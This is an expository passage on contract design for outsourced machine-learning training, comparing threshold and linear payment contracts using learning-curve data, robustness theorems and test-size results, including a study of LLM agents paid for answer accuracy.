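Saig and colleagues prove that a common model of learning satisfies concave MLRP, but only when the training sets are large enough. In that model, accuracy is 1 − βn^(−γ), where n is the number of examples and β and γ are positive constants. The model also assumes that scores are binomial and that every example costs the same. Extra examples always bring diminishing gains in average accuracy, but the chance of passing follows an S-shaped curve. A tiny training set almost never yields a passing model, so the first extra examples barely help. For a neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits and tested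 on 30 items, the curve stops getting steeper at about 2,000 examples. The proof's general guarantee starts at about 4,000.

This restriction is awkward because a learner can always deliver a model trained on 50 examples, or on none. The proof still holds if part of the curve isn't concave, as long as no smaller size is harder to deter than the one just below the target. An S-shaped curve can meet this condition if the target lies well past the bend.

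### Checking one alternative at a time

The *single binding action* algorithm looks for a contract of this kind without first checking whether the curve is concave.

1. Choose one alternative to the target size and ignore all the others.
2. Use the two-level formula to find the cheapest contract that deters this alternative.
3. Work out which size the learner would choose under that contract if it could pick any of them.
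4. If it would choose the target, stop. If not, try the next alternative.

If no alternative works, the principal solves the full linear program. Any contract that the algorithm accepts is optimal. Ignoring incentive conditions cannot raise the required budget, so if the cheapest contract for one condition also satisfies all the others, no contract that satisfies them all can be cheaper.

The algorithm fails in the original three-effort example. Deterring only medium effort requires a payment of 1.32 for eight or more correct answers, but the learner then does best with low effort. Deterring only low effort requires 1.41 for seven or more, but the learner then chooses medium effort. If medium effort costs 0.3 instead, the contract that deters medium effort also deters low effort, so the algorithm succeeds.

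On a laptop, the algorithm typically took about 0.0001 seconds, while the linear program took 0.1 seconds. This thousandfold speedup helps anyone who wants to compare thousands of possible learning curves, though it hardly matters to a hospital that needs one contract.

### Thresholds on real learning curves

Saig and colleagues used *LCDB 1.0*, a public collection of learning curves, to find out how often a threshold is optimal in practice. To build the collection, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) trained 20 standard classifiers on 246 datasets, starting with 16 examples and increasing the number by a factor of about 1.4 at each step. They repeated the training on 25 different splits of the data at each size, so the database records the spread of accuracies as well as the average.

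Saig and colleagues used the curves for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with training sets of 16 to 32,768 examples. They charged the learner one unit per example and assumed a ten-item test. For eight algorithms, they computed the min-budget contract for every size that a contract could induce:

| Algorithm | MLRP held | Threshold optimal | Single-binding-action algorithm succeeded | Extra budget for a threshold |
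|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 0.04% |
| Boosted trees | 100% | 82.4% | 76.5% | 0.71% |
| Logistic regression | 93.8% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 0.00% |
| Perceptron | 68.8% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 0.00% |
| Linear support vector machine | 71.4% | 85.7% | 78.6% | 1.45% |
| Polynomial support vector machine | 100% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 0.24% |
| Radial support vector machine | 100% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 0.04% |
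| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.00% |
| Overall | 92.6% | 92.6% | 87.4% | 0.26% |

A single-threshold contract was optimal in 92.6% of cases, and using one in the other cases cost little. The theorems predict individual results less well. The perceptron often violated MLRP but almost always had an optimal threshold contract. Boosted trees always satisfied MLRP but had the lowest share of optimal threshold contracts. In 3% of cases, the optimal contract paid less for some higher score, which would give the contractor a reason to sabotage its own results.

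The percentages rest on narrow evidence. A threshold was optimal in 125 of 135 cases, but all the cases came from one dataset, and those on the same learning curve are far from independent. *LCDB 1.1*, by Yan, Mohr and Viering, describes a successor database in which about 15% of learning curves either get worse with more data at some point or fail to show steadily diminishing returns. The same tests flagged only about 8% of the curves in the older database, which had fewer training-set sizes. Across 265 datasets, 28% of the curves for the standard neural network had one of these problems, compared with 2% for boosted trees. On MNIST, however, thresholds were optimal more often for the neural network, so a well-behaved average curve is a poor guide to the form of the best contract.

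### Equal accuracy at unequal prices

The neural network and boosted trees also show that the price of outsourcing a model depends on more than its accuracy and the amount of training data. On MNIST, both reach an accuracy of about 0.74 with 362 examples and about 0.94 with 23,170. A hospital that trained its own model would pay the same for either algorithm at these points. If it delegated the work, it would need a budget about 100 units smaller for boosted trees than for the neural network at the lower accuracy, and about 100,000 units larger at the higher one, where the data itself costs only 23,170 units.

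The slopes of the curves explain the difference. At 0.74, boosted trees are overtaking the neural network, so their accuracy is rising faster and a learner who collects less data produces a visibly worse model. At 0.94, the neural network is overtaking boosted trees. A learner using boosted trees could then collect thousands fewer examples with little effect on the test score, so the hospital must pay heavily to discourage this.

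Between accuracies of about 0.92 and 0.94, boosted trees need fewer examples than the neural network and so cost less to run, but delegating the work requires a larger budget. A principal who can specify the algorithm in the contract therefore has a reason to choose one whose accuracy is still improving quickly at the target level.

### What simulated learners leave open

The accuracies in these experiments come from real models, but the learners are simulated and always choose the most profitable training-set size, which a program computes from the full distribution matrix. The results therefore show how often real learning curves have a shape that suits threshold contracts, but not whether a labelling firm would respond to such a contract as the model predicts. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that real providers have partial information and behavioural biases.

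The simulated learner must also choose from a fixed list of training-set sizes. It can collect 11,585 or 16,384 examples but nothing in between, whereas a real learner can stop anywhere. Each extra option adds an incentive condition, which can raise the required budget but never lower it. Suppose that in the three-effort example with the cheaper medium effort, the learner could also reach an accuracy of 0.75 at a cost of 0.7. If the hospital overlooked this option and offered 1.68, the learner would choose the 0.75 model over high effort. The hospital would have to offer about 1.97 to get the model with an accuracy of 0.8.

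## How much effort does pay in proportion to accuracy buy?

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask how much a principal loses by paying a fixed rate per point of accuracy when the learner can stop after any number of examples. They guarantee the principal about 63% of first-best utility, even when the learner does far less work than the principal would order if it could watch.

### A formula for the learning curve

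In their model, a learner who collects n examples delivers a model with an average accuracy of

1 − θ − d/n^p

The constant θ is the error that remains however much data the learner collects, so the best attainable accuracy is 1 − θ. The constant d grows with the complexity of the training algorithm, and p sets how quickly extra data reduces the error. Halving the shortfall from the best attainable accuracy takes twice as much data if p is 1 and four times as much if p is 1/2. The value 1/2 comes from a standard worst-case bound for classifiers, and the value 1 from linear regression.

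Suppose that for the hospital's classifier p is 1, d is 10 and θ is 0.05. Then 100 examples yield an accuracy of 0.85, 1,000 yield 0.94, and 10,000 yield 0.949. Suppose also that each labelled example costs 20 cents and that, as in the earlier comparison of the two kinds of principal, the hospital values $1,000 as much as five percentage points of accuracy, so one point is worth $200. The cost per example α is then 0.2, the weight on money β is 0.00005, and their product αβ is 0.00001.

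### How much data the principal would order

If the hospital could see the learner's work, it would pay αn for n examples and nothing more. Its utility would be

1 − θ − d/n^p − αβn

The hospital should keep ordering examples until the accuracy gained from the next one, pd/n^(p+1), is worth no more than its price, αβ. Setting the two equal gives the first-best sample size:

n* = (pd / αβ)^(1/(p+1))

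For the hospital, n* is 1,000. The data costs $200, which is worth as much to the hospital as one percentage point of accuracy, so its first-best utility is 0.94 − 0.01 = 0.93. At n*, the money spent on data is always worth p times the remaining shortfall d/n*^p, so first-best utility is 1 − θ − (p+1)d/n*^p.

The formula for n* does not include the best attainable accuracy. A harder task lowers the learning curve by the same amount everywhere, so the next example adds as much accuracy as it would on an easy task. The hospital would order 1,000 examples for either task.

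### How the learner responds to a linear contract

Under a linear contract with slope c, the learner expects to receive c times the model's accuracy. It chooses n to maximize

c(1 − θ − d/n^p) − αn

and the answer is n = (cpd/α)^(1/(p+1)). This is easier to read in terms of the share s = βc, the fraction of the accuracy's value that the principal pays out. The learner's choice is then

n = s^(1/(p+1)) · n*

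The learner collects the first-best amount only if the share s is 1, in which case the hospital pays out the model's full value to it and has zero utility. But a small share buys a disproportionate amount of data. When p is 1, the sample size grows with the square root of the share, so a quarter of the value buys half the first-best amount and a hundredth buys a tenth.

The learner might also save money by using lower-quality labels. In an appendix, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it choose a quality q, where 1 means that every label is correct and 0 means that the labels are random. Suppose that p is 1, an unlabelled example costs 25 cents, and labelling it at quality q costs q² dollars. The cheapest way to reach any given accuracy is then to buy labels of quality 0.5, of which one in four is wrong. A hospital doing the work itself would choose the same quality, so in this version of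 the model the contract changes only how many examples the learner collects. The result depends on bad labels merely slowing down learning, and does not cover labels that are systematically wrong.

### Where the 63% comes from

The principal keeps a fraction 1 − s of the accuracy's value, so its utility is (1 − s) times the accuracy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose the share

s = 1/(p+1)^((p+1)/p)

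which means a slope of s/β. The learner responds by collecting n*/(p+1)^(1/p) examples. Dividing the sample size by (p+1)^(1/p) multiplies the shortfall by p + 1, so the accuracy becomes 1 − θ − (p+1)d/n*^p. This is exactly the first-best utility. The principal keeps 1 − s of it, so the contract secures that fraction of the first-best.

| p | Share paid to the learner | Examples collected, compared with first-best | Fraction of first-best utility |
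|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 37% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 39% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 44% | 70% |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |

As p approaches zero, (p+1)^((p+1)/p) approaches e, about 2.718. For larger p it is greater than e, which makes the share smaller and the guarantee better. The principal therefore always gets at least 1 − 1/e of the first-best, or about 63%.

Both sides care only about averages, so the spread of the scores doesn't matter. Even a one-item test gives the learner the right incentive, as long as the item is a fair draw from the task.

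### What the principal has to know

The share depends only on p, and the slope also depends on β. The principal can work out both without knowing the best attainable accuracy, the cost of an example or the complexity of the training algorithm. It does have to know that the learner will accept the deal. If θ is no higher than some bound θ̄, the learner at least breaks even whenever

α ≤ (p / (β d^(1/p))) · ((1 − θ̄) / (p+1)²)^((p+1)/p)

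With p equal to 1, this simplifies to αβ ≤ (1 − θ̄)²/(16d). A hospital that is sure an accuracy of 0.7 is attainable can offer a quarter of the value without knowing the label price or the exact limit on accuracy, as long as a label costs no more than about $61. If examples cost more than the condition allows, the principal has to raise the slope to the point where the learner breaks even. That point depends on θ, α and d, so the principal again needs detailed knowledge to set the contract, although the guaranteed fraction stays the same.

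The power law is also an assumption. Formulas like this one usually give an upper bound on a model's error, so the true error curve may be lower. Suppose that d is really 1 and the hospital still offers a quarter of the value. The learner collects only 158 examples but delivers a model with an accuracy of 0.944, which is better than the hospital expected. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the principal still gets the accuracy in such cases but pays more than it would if it knew the true curve. They leave open how a learner would behave if it discovered the true curve while collecting data.

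### A good deal with little data

The guaranteed contract pays the hospital's learner $50 per percentage point. If the hospital knows the whole curve, it can do better by choosing the linear contract whose share s maximizes (1 − s)(0.95 − 0.01/√s). In that contract, s is about 3.1%, or $6.18 per percentage point.

| Arrangement | Examples | Accuracy | Payment | Learner's cost | Hospital's utility |
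|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 1,000 | 0.940 | $200 | $200 | 0.930 |
| Guaranteed linear contract | 500 | 0.930 | $4,650 | $100 | 0.698 |
| Best linear contract | 176 | 0.893 | $552 | $35 | 0.866 |
| No payment, guessing model | 0 | 0.500 | $0 | $0 | 0.500 |

The hospital gets nearly three times as much data under the guaranteed contract as under the best linear contract, but ends up much worse off. The extra 324 examples cost the learner $65 to collect and raise accuracy by less than four percentage points, while the hospital pays about $4,100 more. A linear contract can't pay a higher rate for only the last few points.

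Cheaper data widens the gap between utility and effort, each measured as a share of its first-best level. If labels cost a thousandth as much, the hospital would order about 31,600 examples in the first-best. Under the best linear contract, it would get about 1,740 examples, or 5.5% as many, and still secure 99% of first-best utility. The learning curve is so flat at that point that the missing examples would hardly improve accuracy. The contract therefore does much better when judged by the hospital's utility than by the learner's effort.

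Only the second question matters to a hospital whose utility is proportional to accuracy, as the model assumes. But the last few points of accuracy may be worth more than the first few, for instance if regulators won't approve a classifier that scores below 0.93. The guarantee does not apply in that case. If the hospital paid $6.18 per point, the learner would deliver a model that scores below 0.93, which the hospital couldn't use.

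### Paying for accuracy that costs nothing

At $50 per point, a learner who collects no data and delivers the guessing model earns $2,500. More than half of the $4,650 in the guaranteed contract therefore pays for accuracy the hospital could have had for free.

One remedy is to pay only for accuracy above 50%. An additional example is still worth as much to the learner, so the learner still collects 500 examples, but the payment falls to $2,150 and the hospital's utility rises from 0.70 to 0.82. The test must be long enough that a trained model almost never scores below 50%. A single-item test does not work because its only possible scores are 0% and 100%.

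The 63% guarantee is also less impressive because guessing gives some accuracy without any payment. A hospital that pays nothing and uses the guessing model already gets 54% of its first-best utility. The guaranteed contract achieves only 46% of the possible improvement over guessing, while the best linear contract achieves 85%.

The problem is more serious when data is expensive. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that their factor is the best possible, because for any θ, p and d there are values of α and β at which no linear contract secures a larger fraction. For the hospital's learning curve, this happens when a label costs about $72. The first-best is then 53 examples and a utility of 0.57, and the best linear contract, at $50 per point, should yield 26 examples and a utility of 0.43. But a learner would make a profit of $950 by collecting those 26 examples and $2,500 by delivering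 the guessing model. The proof establishes only that the learner at least breaks even. Its formula excludes guessing, because accuracy falls without limit as the sample size approaches zero. When labels are this expensive, the hospital does best to pay nothing and guess at random itself.

### How far linear contracts can fall short

Economists and computer scientists have compared linear contracts with the best possible ones in settings outside machine learning. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first costs the agent nothing and is worth 1 to the principal, and the second costs the agent 4/3 and is worth 3. A bonus of 4/3 for the better result is enough to make the agent choose the second action, and it leaves the principal with 5/3. A linear contract has to give the agent two thirds of the value of either result to make the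 second action worthwhile. The principal then pays 2 and keeps 1, the same amount it would get from the first action without paying anything.

The loss can grow when the agent has more actions to choose from. Suppose that three actions are worth 1, 10 and 100 to the principal and cost the agent 0, 8.1 and 97.2, so that the surplus is 1, 1.9 and 2.8. The principal must offer 90% of the value to get the second action and 99% to get the third, and either share leaves it with 1. If the result reveals which action the agent took, paying 97.2 for only the best result would leave the principal with 2.8.

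Dütting and colleagues generalize examples of this kind into limits. With n actions, the best contract can be up to n times as good for the principal as the best linear one. The gap also grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the actions' highest and lowest expected values, and the same holds for the ratio between their highest and lowest costs. The number of possible outcomes gives no limit once there are three or more. These bounds are tight even when MLRP holds, so the condition that makes threshold contracts cheap does not reduce the worst-case loss from a linear one. Large losses are possible only when there are many actions and both their values and their costs vary enormously.

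The first of these limits is useless here because a learner who can collect any number of examples has unlimited actions. The limit based on the spread in values is more helpful, because a classifier can be at most twice as accurate as one that is right half the time. For accuracies between 0.5 and 1, it guarantees at least half of first-best utility, but a principal who pays nothing and accepts a guess gets that much too. The power law rules out cases like the one with three actions, in which each step up costs almost as much as it is worth. This allowed Ananthakrishnan and colleagues to prove a better constant for any number of examples.

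### When the principal knows only averages

The case for linear contracts is stronger when the principal is badly informed, because the theoretically optimal contract can depend on tiny details of the probabilities of different results. In one example in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, the optimal contract pays 3.93 for a result worth 5 and nothing for a result worth 5.2.

Dütting and colleagues therefore consider a principal who knows the cost and average result of every action but not how the results vary around the average. They prove that a linear contract gives this principal the best worst-case utility. A straight line can be drawn through any contract's payments for the worst and best results. If the payment for some result in between lies above this line, then in the worst case the action the principal wants often produces that overpaid result, while all other actions produce only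 the two extremes. The agent chooses the same action as it would if all payments lay on the line, but the principal pays more for it. A separate argument covers payments below the line. The line may include a fixed fee, and dropping the fee saves money without changing the agent's choice.

The hospital is in nearly the same position if it knows the average learning curve but not how much the accuracy of individual models varies. A threshold contract is then risky, because the learner's chance of passing depends on that variation.

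### Shortcuts the principal has not thought of

The learner may also have options the principal has never considered, such as using a similar dataset from an earlier job or a model that already does the task fairly well. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies a principal who knows some of the agent's actions, suspects there may be others, and judges each contract by its worst possible result.

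A linear contract guarantees this principal a minimum expected payoff. Suppose it pays the agent a third of the output, and a known action would give the agent an expected profit of 400. The agent will take an unknown action only if that action earns it at least 400. The principal keeps twice what it pays the agent, so its expected payoff is at least 800. Carroll proves that no contract guarantees more than the best linear one. If the known action has cost c and expected output y, the best share to pay the agent is √(c/y), which guarantees the principal (√y − √c)².

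For the hospital, the known actions are the points on the learning curve, and collecting about 223 examples gives the best guarantee. The best share is then about 5%, or $9.92 per percentage point. A learner with no other options collects those 223 examples, delivers an accuracy of 0.905 and makes a profit of $853. The hospital's utility is 0.86, almost as high as under the best linear contract. If the learner secretly owns a model that is right 86% of the time, it can make the same $853 by delivering that model. In this worst case, the hospital's utility is 0.82.

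Suppose the contract instead pays a bonus of $400 for an accuracy of 0.94 or more, measured without error. A learner who collects 1,000 examples then makes a profit of $200. If the learner can also get a free model that has a 50% chance of reaching 0.94 and is otherwise always wrong, delivering that model also earns $200 on average, but gives the hospital an average accuracy of only 0.47. A linear contract gives the learner no reason to prefer such gambles, because the average payment falls whenever average accuracy does.

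The theorem protects the principal's payoff but does not guarantee any effort from the agent. In the worst case for the hospital, the learner collects no data. Carroll's proof depends on limited liability and on the principal's uncertainty about the agent's options. If the principal knew all the options, the best contract would generally not be linear.

Carroll compared only fixed contracts. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) allows the principal to draw a contract at random and show it to the agent before work begins. The draw hedges against the agent's unknown actions, because no single set of them is the worst case for every contract that might be drawn. Randomizing can improve the principal's guarantee by an arbitrarily large factor. Every contract that might be drawn is still linear, so only the rate is random. The benefit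 disappears if the agent's options can depend on the result of the draw.

### Getting the share wrong

A principal who prefers a linear contract still has to choose a rate. In the hospital's case, choosing the wrong rate lowers utility only slightly. Doubling the best share from 3.1% to 6.2% lowers utility from 0.866 to 0.854, and halving it lowers utility to 0.856. Dütting and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey why it is generally safer to set the share too high than too low. A higher share never makes the agent choose a less productive action, so the principal loses at most the extra payment. If the share is slightly too low, the agent may switch to a much worse action.

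The best share is also comparatively easy to learn from data. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (2026) shows that the number of samples needed to find a nearly optimal share does not depend on how many actions the agent can take or how many outcomes are possible. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) proves that linear contracts come close to the best possible contract when the principal is sufficiently unsure what kind of agent it faces.

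### When the agent also chooses its tools

An agent paid for accuracy may choose which tool to use as well as how hard to work. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a linear contract for an agent that answers questions with language models and secretly chooses which model and how many tokens to use. Effort here means running trained models rather than collecting data or training, but the incentive problem is the same.

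Their accuracy curve levels off faster than a power law. With x tokens, a model reaches an accuracy of

M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is its ceiling and k the speed at which it approaches the ceiling. If a token costs c, the agent spends nothing until its share exceeds τ = c/(Mk). Above that point it spends (1/k) · ln(s/τ) tokens. The principal's payoff is M(1 + τ − s − τ/s), and the best share is √τ. A principal that controlled the tokens itself would use (1/k) · ln(1/τ) of them. The best linear contract for a single model therefore buys exactly half of the first-best effort, whatever the price of a token. Under the power law, by contrast, the fraction shrinks as data gets cheaper.

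With two models available, the agent chooses the more profitable one. If the cheaper model becomes profitable first as the share rises, the agent uses it until the share reaches a switching point, then moves to the better model. If the formula √τ gives a share at which the agent would still choose the cheaper model, the principal must raise the share to the switching point to get the better one.

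Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to six small open-weight models on two benchmarks, MATH (mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions). They added a start-up phase in which a model uses tokens without producing answers. The fitted curves closely matched the measured accuracies. On MATH, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 levelled off at 50% accuracy, and a three-billion-parameter version at 82%. In this comparison, each token of the larger model cost four times as much.

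The best share for the larger model alone would be about 23%, but the agent does not switch to it until the share reaches about 37%. According to the fitted curves, the principal should pay the 37%, because it would then get about 70% accuracy and keep 45 percentage points' worth of value. With the smaller model, at that model's best share of 14%, it would get 43% accuracy and keep 37 points. In another pairing, the agent would not use the more capable model at any share up to 100%, because that model's higher price and long start-up phase outweighed its accuracy. Sreenivas and Larson chose the token prices themselves, mostly so that a switch would occur, so the experiments are better evidence for the shape of the curves than for the size of the shares.

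They also tested whether an agent could find its best response by trial and error. A simple learning algorithm received random shares over 2,000 rounds of 16 questions each, and in most pairings its switching point ended up within 10 to 15% of the predicted one. When three larger language models made the choices instead, with only the last 20 rounds to learn from, they moved to the better model as the share rose. But all three used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable, so the same share produced less effort than the theory predicts.

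## How large must the test be, and which contract does its size favour?

A test must be large enough to tell good work from luck, but small enough that the principal still needs a learner. Saig and colleagues point out that a learner can do poor work and still score well by chance on a small test set. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that a principal with a very large test set could train its own model on it. With 1,000 labelled cases, for example, the hospital could train the model it would order in the first-best, if it had the staff.

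### From one item to a hundred

On a test with a single item, the threshold contract and the linear contract are the same: a fixed sum for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Take the learner who can deliver an accuracy of 0.8 for free or 0.9 at a cost of 1. Working hard raises its chance of a right answer by ten percentage points, so the sum has to be 10, and the principal pays 9 on average. With more items, the two contracts part ways:

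| Test items | Pass mark | Threshold contract: largest payment | Threshold contract: average payment | Linear contract: largest payment | Linear contract: average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.78 | 2.04 | 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 26 | 1.76 | 1.45 | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 86 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 10 | 9 |

A longer test greatly improves the threshold contract but not the linear one, under which only the average payment matters to the learner. On a 100-item test with a pass mark of 86, a diligent learner passes about 93% of the time and a lazy one 8% of the time, so under the threshold contract the principal has to promise only slightly more than the work costs. With 400 items, the largest payment would be within 1% of that cost.

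The min-pay contract requires an impractically large prize on a long test. On a 100-item test, a diligent learner gets a perfect score only about once in 37,600 attempts, so the prize for one has to be about 37,600 times the cost of the work.

The figures in the table depend on the lazy model being much less accurate than the diligent one. If the lazy model had an accuracy of 0.89, a 100-item test would require a payment of about 7.7, and the principal would need about 7,700 items to reduce the payment to 1.18. Detecting an accuracy gap one tenth as large takes nearly 80 times as many items.

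### Test size on a real learning curve

Saig and colleagues used their learning curves for handwritten digits to measure how test size affects the required budget, with a target accuracy of 0.85. The neural network needs more examples than boosted trees to reach this accuracy, and it required a larger budget at every test size. Both budgets fell as the test grew, and so did the difference between them. Even with tests of reasonable size, the principal had to promise more than the data cost.

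The proof that a single threshold is optimal holds only above a certain number of training examples, and that number rises with the length of the test. For the neural network, it is roughly 240 for a ten-item test, about 4,000 for 30 items and more than 100,000 for 100. The formula is conservative, though, because the curve of the learner's chance of passing actually stops getting steeper near the training-set size at which true accuracy equals the pass mark. For a given pass mark, that size hardly changes as the test gets longer.

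### Large enough to measure, too small to learn from

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues ask whether a test set can be big enough to make hidden effort almost irrelevant while still being too small to train on. They call hidden action *insignificant at level ε* if the first-best contract, offered to a learner the principal cannot watch, gives the principal within ε of the best utility any contract could achieve. According to their theorem, a test set of order

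(1/ε²) · log(d/ε)

is enough, where d measures the complexity of the training algorithm. Learning a model within ε of the best accuracy takes on the order of d/ε² examples. The difference arises because measuring one finished model is equally hard however complicated the model is, whereas finding a good model gets harder as the range of candidates grows.

The theorem gives no constants, so only the ratio of test size to training size is informative. For ε = 0.05 and d = 1,000, testing takes about a hundredth as many examples as training. For d = 10, it takes about half as many, so a useful test set is nearly large enough to train the model without outsourcing. The result therefore matters most for complex models.

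The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that a score on m test items differs from the true accuracy by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mε²). The first-best contract pays the cost of the first-best number of examples, n*, if the score reaches the accuracy that n* examples should yield. A learner who aims more than ε above this threshold is almost always paid, while one who aims more than ε below it almost never is. Aiming above the threshold is therefore better for the learner, as long as the extra data costs less than the payment.

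That comparison leaves out the learner's option of collecting no data. Because the contract pays exactly the cost of n* examples, a learner who collects that many breaks even only if it is certain to pass. Suppose the hospital pays $200, the price of 1,000 examples, for a score of at least 0.94 on 100 test items. A learner who collects 1,000 examples passes only 61% of the time and expects to lose $79. It would also expect to lose money if it collected more or fewer examples, so it collects none and delivers the guessing model. To make collecting data worthwhile, the principal has to lower the pass mark, raise the payment or both.

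With slack, a medium-sized test works well. If the hospital offers $250 for 90 or more correct answers out of 100, the learner does best with about 350 examples, which give an accuracy of 0.92. The learner passes 84% of the time, and the hospital pays $210 on average. The hospital's utility is 0.91, compared with 0.93 in the first-best and 0.87 under the best linear contract. At 20 cents a label, labelling the 100 test cases costs $20, which lowers utility by only 0.001. Training on those cases instead would give the hospital a model with an accuracy of 0.85.

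### Two levels of pay and a lenient pass mark

*Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) shows how quickly a contract approaches the first-best as the test grows, for a risk-averse agent who chooses from a finite list of actions. The principal sees m independent signals of the chosen action, such as m test items, and wants to get the agent to take a particular action as cheaply as possible.

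The extra cost of not seeing the action provably shrinks exponentially as the number of signals, m, grows, and a contract with only two levels of pay achieves the fastest possible rate. Under linear pay, the extra cost shrinks only in proportion to 1/m. In one worked example, a worker either works or does not, and each signal is the worker's effort (0 or 1) plus noise. The first-best cost, which assumes the action is seen, is about 16.1. With ten signals, the best two-level contract costs at most 0.58 above this, and the best linear contract costs 1.3 above it. With 20 signals, the figures are 0.004 and 0.65. Linear pay is better than the two-level contract plotted for this example only when there are very few signals.

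This is because a risk-averse agent demands compensation for uncertain pay, which adds a cost for the principal roughly proportional to the variance of the agent's utility from its pay. Linear pay varies with the score, whose variance is proportional to 1/m. Two-level pay is constant around the score that a diligent agent is likely to get, so its only risk is the rare event of failing the test.

The pass mark should therefore be lenient. Lowering it makes a diligent agent less likely to fail, so the principal pays less compensation for risk. It also makes a lazy agent more likely to pass, but on a long test a lazy agent still fails nearly every time. For a very long test, the best pass mark is just above a lazy agent's average score. Frick and colleagues cite survey evidence that firms with bonus schemes most often pay the bonus to at least three quarters of their workers.

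The advice changes if the agent cannot be paid little enough to wipe out its profit from shirking. The learner in the earlier examples is in this position, since it can deliver a free model and never pays a fine. Frick and colleagues show that the principal then has to worry equally about failing diligent agents and passing lazy ones, because lazy agents who pass raise the profit that the principal must leave to a diligent one. The best pass mark moves up to the score that is equally likely under both actions. For a learner choosing between accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9, the best pass mark on a very long test is:

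| Learner | What the principal minimizes | Best pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes risk, can be held to zero profit | Average payment | Just above 80% |
| Dislikes risk, keeps a profit because of limited liability | Average payment | About 85.5% |
| Risk neutral, limited liability | Largest payment | About 85.5% |
| Risk neutral, limited liability | Average payment | 100% |

The best pass mark therefore depends on the learner's attitude to risk and on the lowest payment the principal may make, and a longer test does not remove these differences.

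### When the learner can shave off a few examples

The exponential rate at which the extra cost falls depends on the cheaper action that is hardest to tell apart from the one the principal wants. If a risk-averse learner can choose only between 0.8 and 0.9, the extra cost under a lenient pass mark eventually halves with every 16 more test items. If it can also choose 0.89, each halving takes about 1,300 more items. If it can stop after any number of examples, it always has a closer alternative, and the extra cost no longer falls exponentially. Frick and colleagues noted this and left the continuous case open.

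Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, solve it for people who are paid to compare pairs of answers from language models. Effort is the share of comparisons that the annotator makes carefully instead of at random, and it can take any value from 0 to 1. The company checks m labels, each of which passes with a probability that rises with effort. The annotator again dislikes risk. The gap between the principal's utility and the first-best shrinks in proportion to

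- 1/√(I·m·log m) under the best two-level contract
- 1/(I·m) under the best linear contract

Here I is the *Fisher information*, which measures how much a single checked item reveals about small changes in effort. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can close the gap faster than 1/(I·m). Linear pay therefore closes the gap at the best possible rate, though some other contract may still be better by a constant factor. Halving the gap takes twice as many checks under linear pay and nearly four times as many under two-level pay.

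The ranking reverses because it depends on how small a cut in effort the agent can make. When the next action down is clearly worse, an agent who takes it will almost certainly fail a long test, so the threat of failing deters shirking even though a diligent agent will almost certainly pass. When effort is continuous, an agent who was almost certain to pass would cut its effort slightly, since that would hardly change its chances, and would keep cutting until the risk of failing became noticeable. The bonus motivates the last bit of effort only if that effort still affects the agent's chance of passing.

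Liu and colleagues quantify this. The reward for a little more effort, plotted against effort, is a bell-shaped curve centred near the pass mark, with a width proportional to 1/√m. The agent raises effort past the pass mark until this reward falls to the cost of the extra effort, which happens at a distance above the mark proportional to √(log m / m). At that effort, the chance of scoring exactly the pass mark is of order 1/m, and adding up the chances of all lower scores gives a failure rate of order 1/√(m·log m). The gap is the compensation for this risk. Linear pay avoids the problem because each bit of extra effort earns the same amount at any level of effort.

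The two theorems also measure the gap against different benchmarks. If the possible effort levels lie a distance r apart, the best available level may differ slightly from the ideal one, which costs the principal an amount of order r². The exponential rate describes convergence to this lower benchmark. Liu and colleagues argue that a grid of effort levels is unnatural for annotation, and the same objection applies to training data, which a learner can usually buy one label at a time. A learner who had to buy data in large fixed batches would be closer to the finite case.

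Fisher information also shows why a good model is harder to supervise than a mediocre one. For a learner who collects n examples and delivers an accuracy a, the information that one test item gives about proportional changes in n is

(n × slope of the learning curve)² / (a(1 − a))

On the hospital's curve, this is about 0.078 at 100 examples and 0.0018 at 1,000. Detecting a learner who saves 10% of the data would take roughly 44 times as many test items at 1,000 examples as at 100, because the curve is much flatter at 1,000.

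### Whether linear pay wins for a learner who cannot be fined

Neither rate describes the basic model of outsourced training, in which the learner is risk neutral but protected by limited liability. Liu and colleagues note that if the principal could charge a risk-neutral learner up front, a linear contract would achieve the first-best with a test of any size. Limited liability rules out that charge, so the linear contract that pays 10 for a perfect score costs 9 on average even on a test of a million items. The hospital's learner can choose any number of examples, yet on a 100-item test the threshold contract gives the hospital more utility than the best linear contract.

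A principal can combine the two shapes by paying in proportion to the score above a floor. For the learner who can deliver an accuracy of 0.8 for free, a payment of 0.119 for each correct answer beyond 80 out of 100 is enough to buy an accuracy of 0.9. The average payment is 1.19 and the largest is 2.38, compared with 1.09 and 1.18 under the threshold contract. However, the learner's pay keeps rising with its accuracy, so there is no pass mark for it to settle just above. The test must be long, because a lazy learner often exceeds the floor by luck on a short one.

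### Stopping the test early

Test items may cost money, for instance because a doctor has to label each case. The principal then has to decide how much testing to buy, but need not decide in advance. In *Optimal Monitoring Design*, Georgiadis and Szentes (2020) study a principal who buys information bit by bit at a constant price and can stop at any time. The agent dislikes risk, has limited liability and chooses effort from a continuous range.

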